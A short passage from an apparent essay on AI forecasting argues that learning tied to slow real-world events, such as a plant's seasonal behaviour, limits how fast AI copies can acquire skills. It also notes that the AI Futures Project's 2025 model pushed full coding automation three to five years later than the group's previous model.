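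Some learning can't speed up this way. A copy can read everything about chemical plants in an afternoon, but it takes a year to see how one plant behaves in every season, and customers answer questions at human speed. Learning that depends on slow events could take a year or more, for a generalist as much as for a specialist. Subjects with good texts and quick tests seem more likely to take weeks or months, if the system can learn as efficiently as a person. Present models often need far more practice than a person does.

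Other assumptions affect the forecasts more. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, a longer delay than Byrnes allowed for retraining. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before then.
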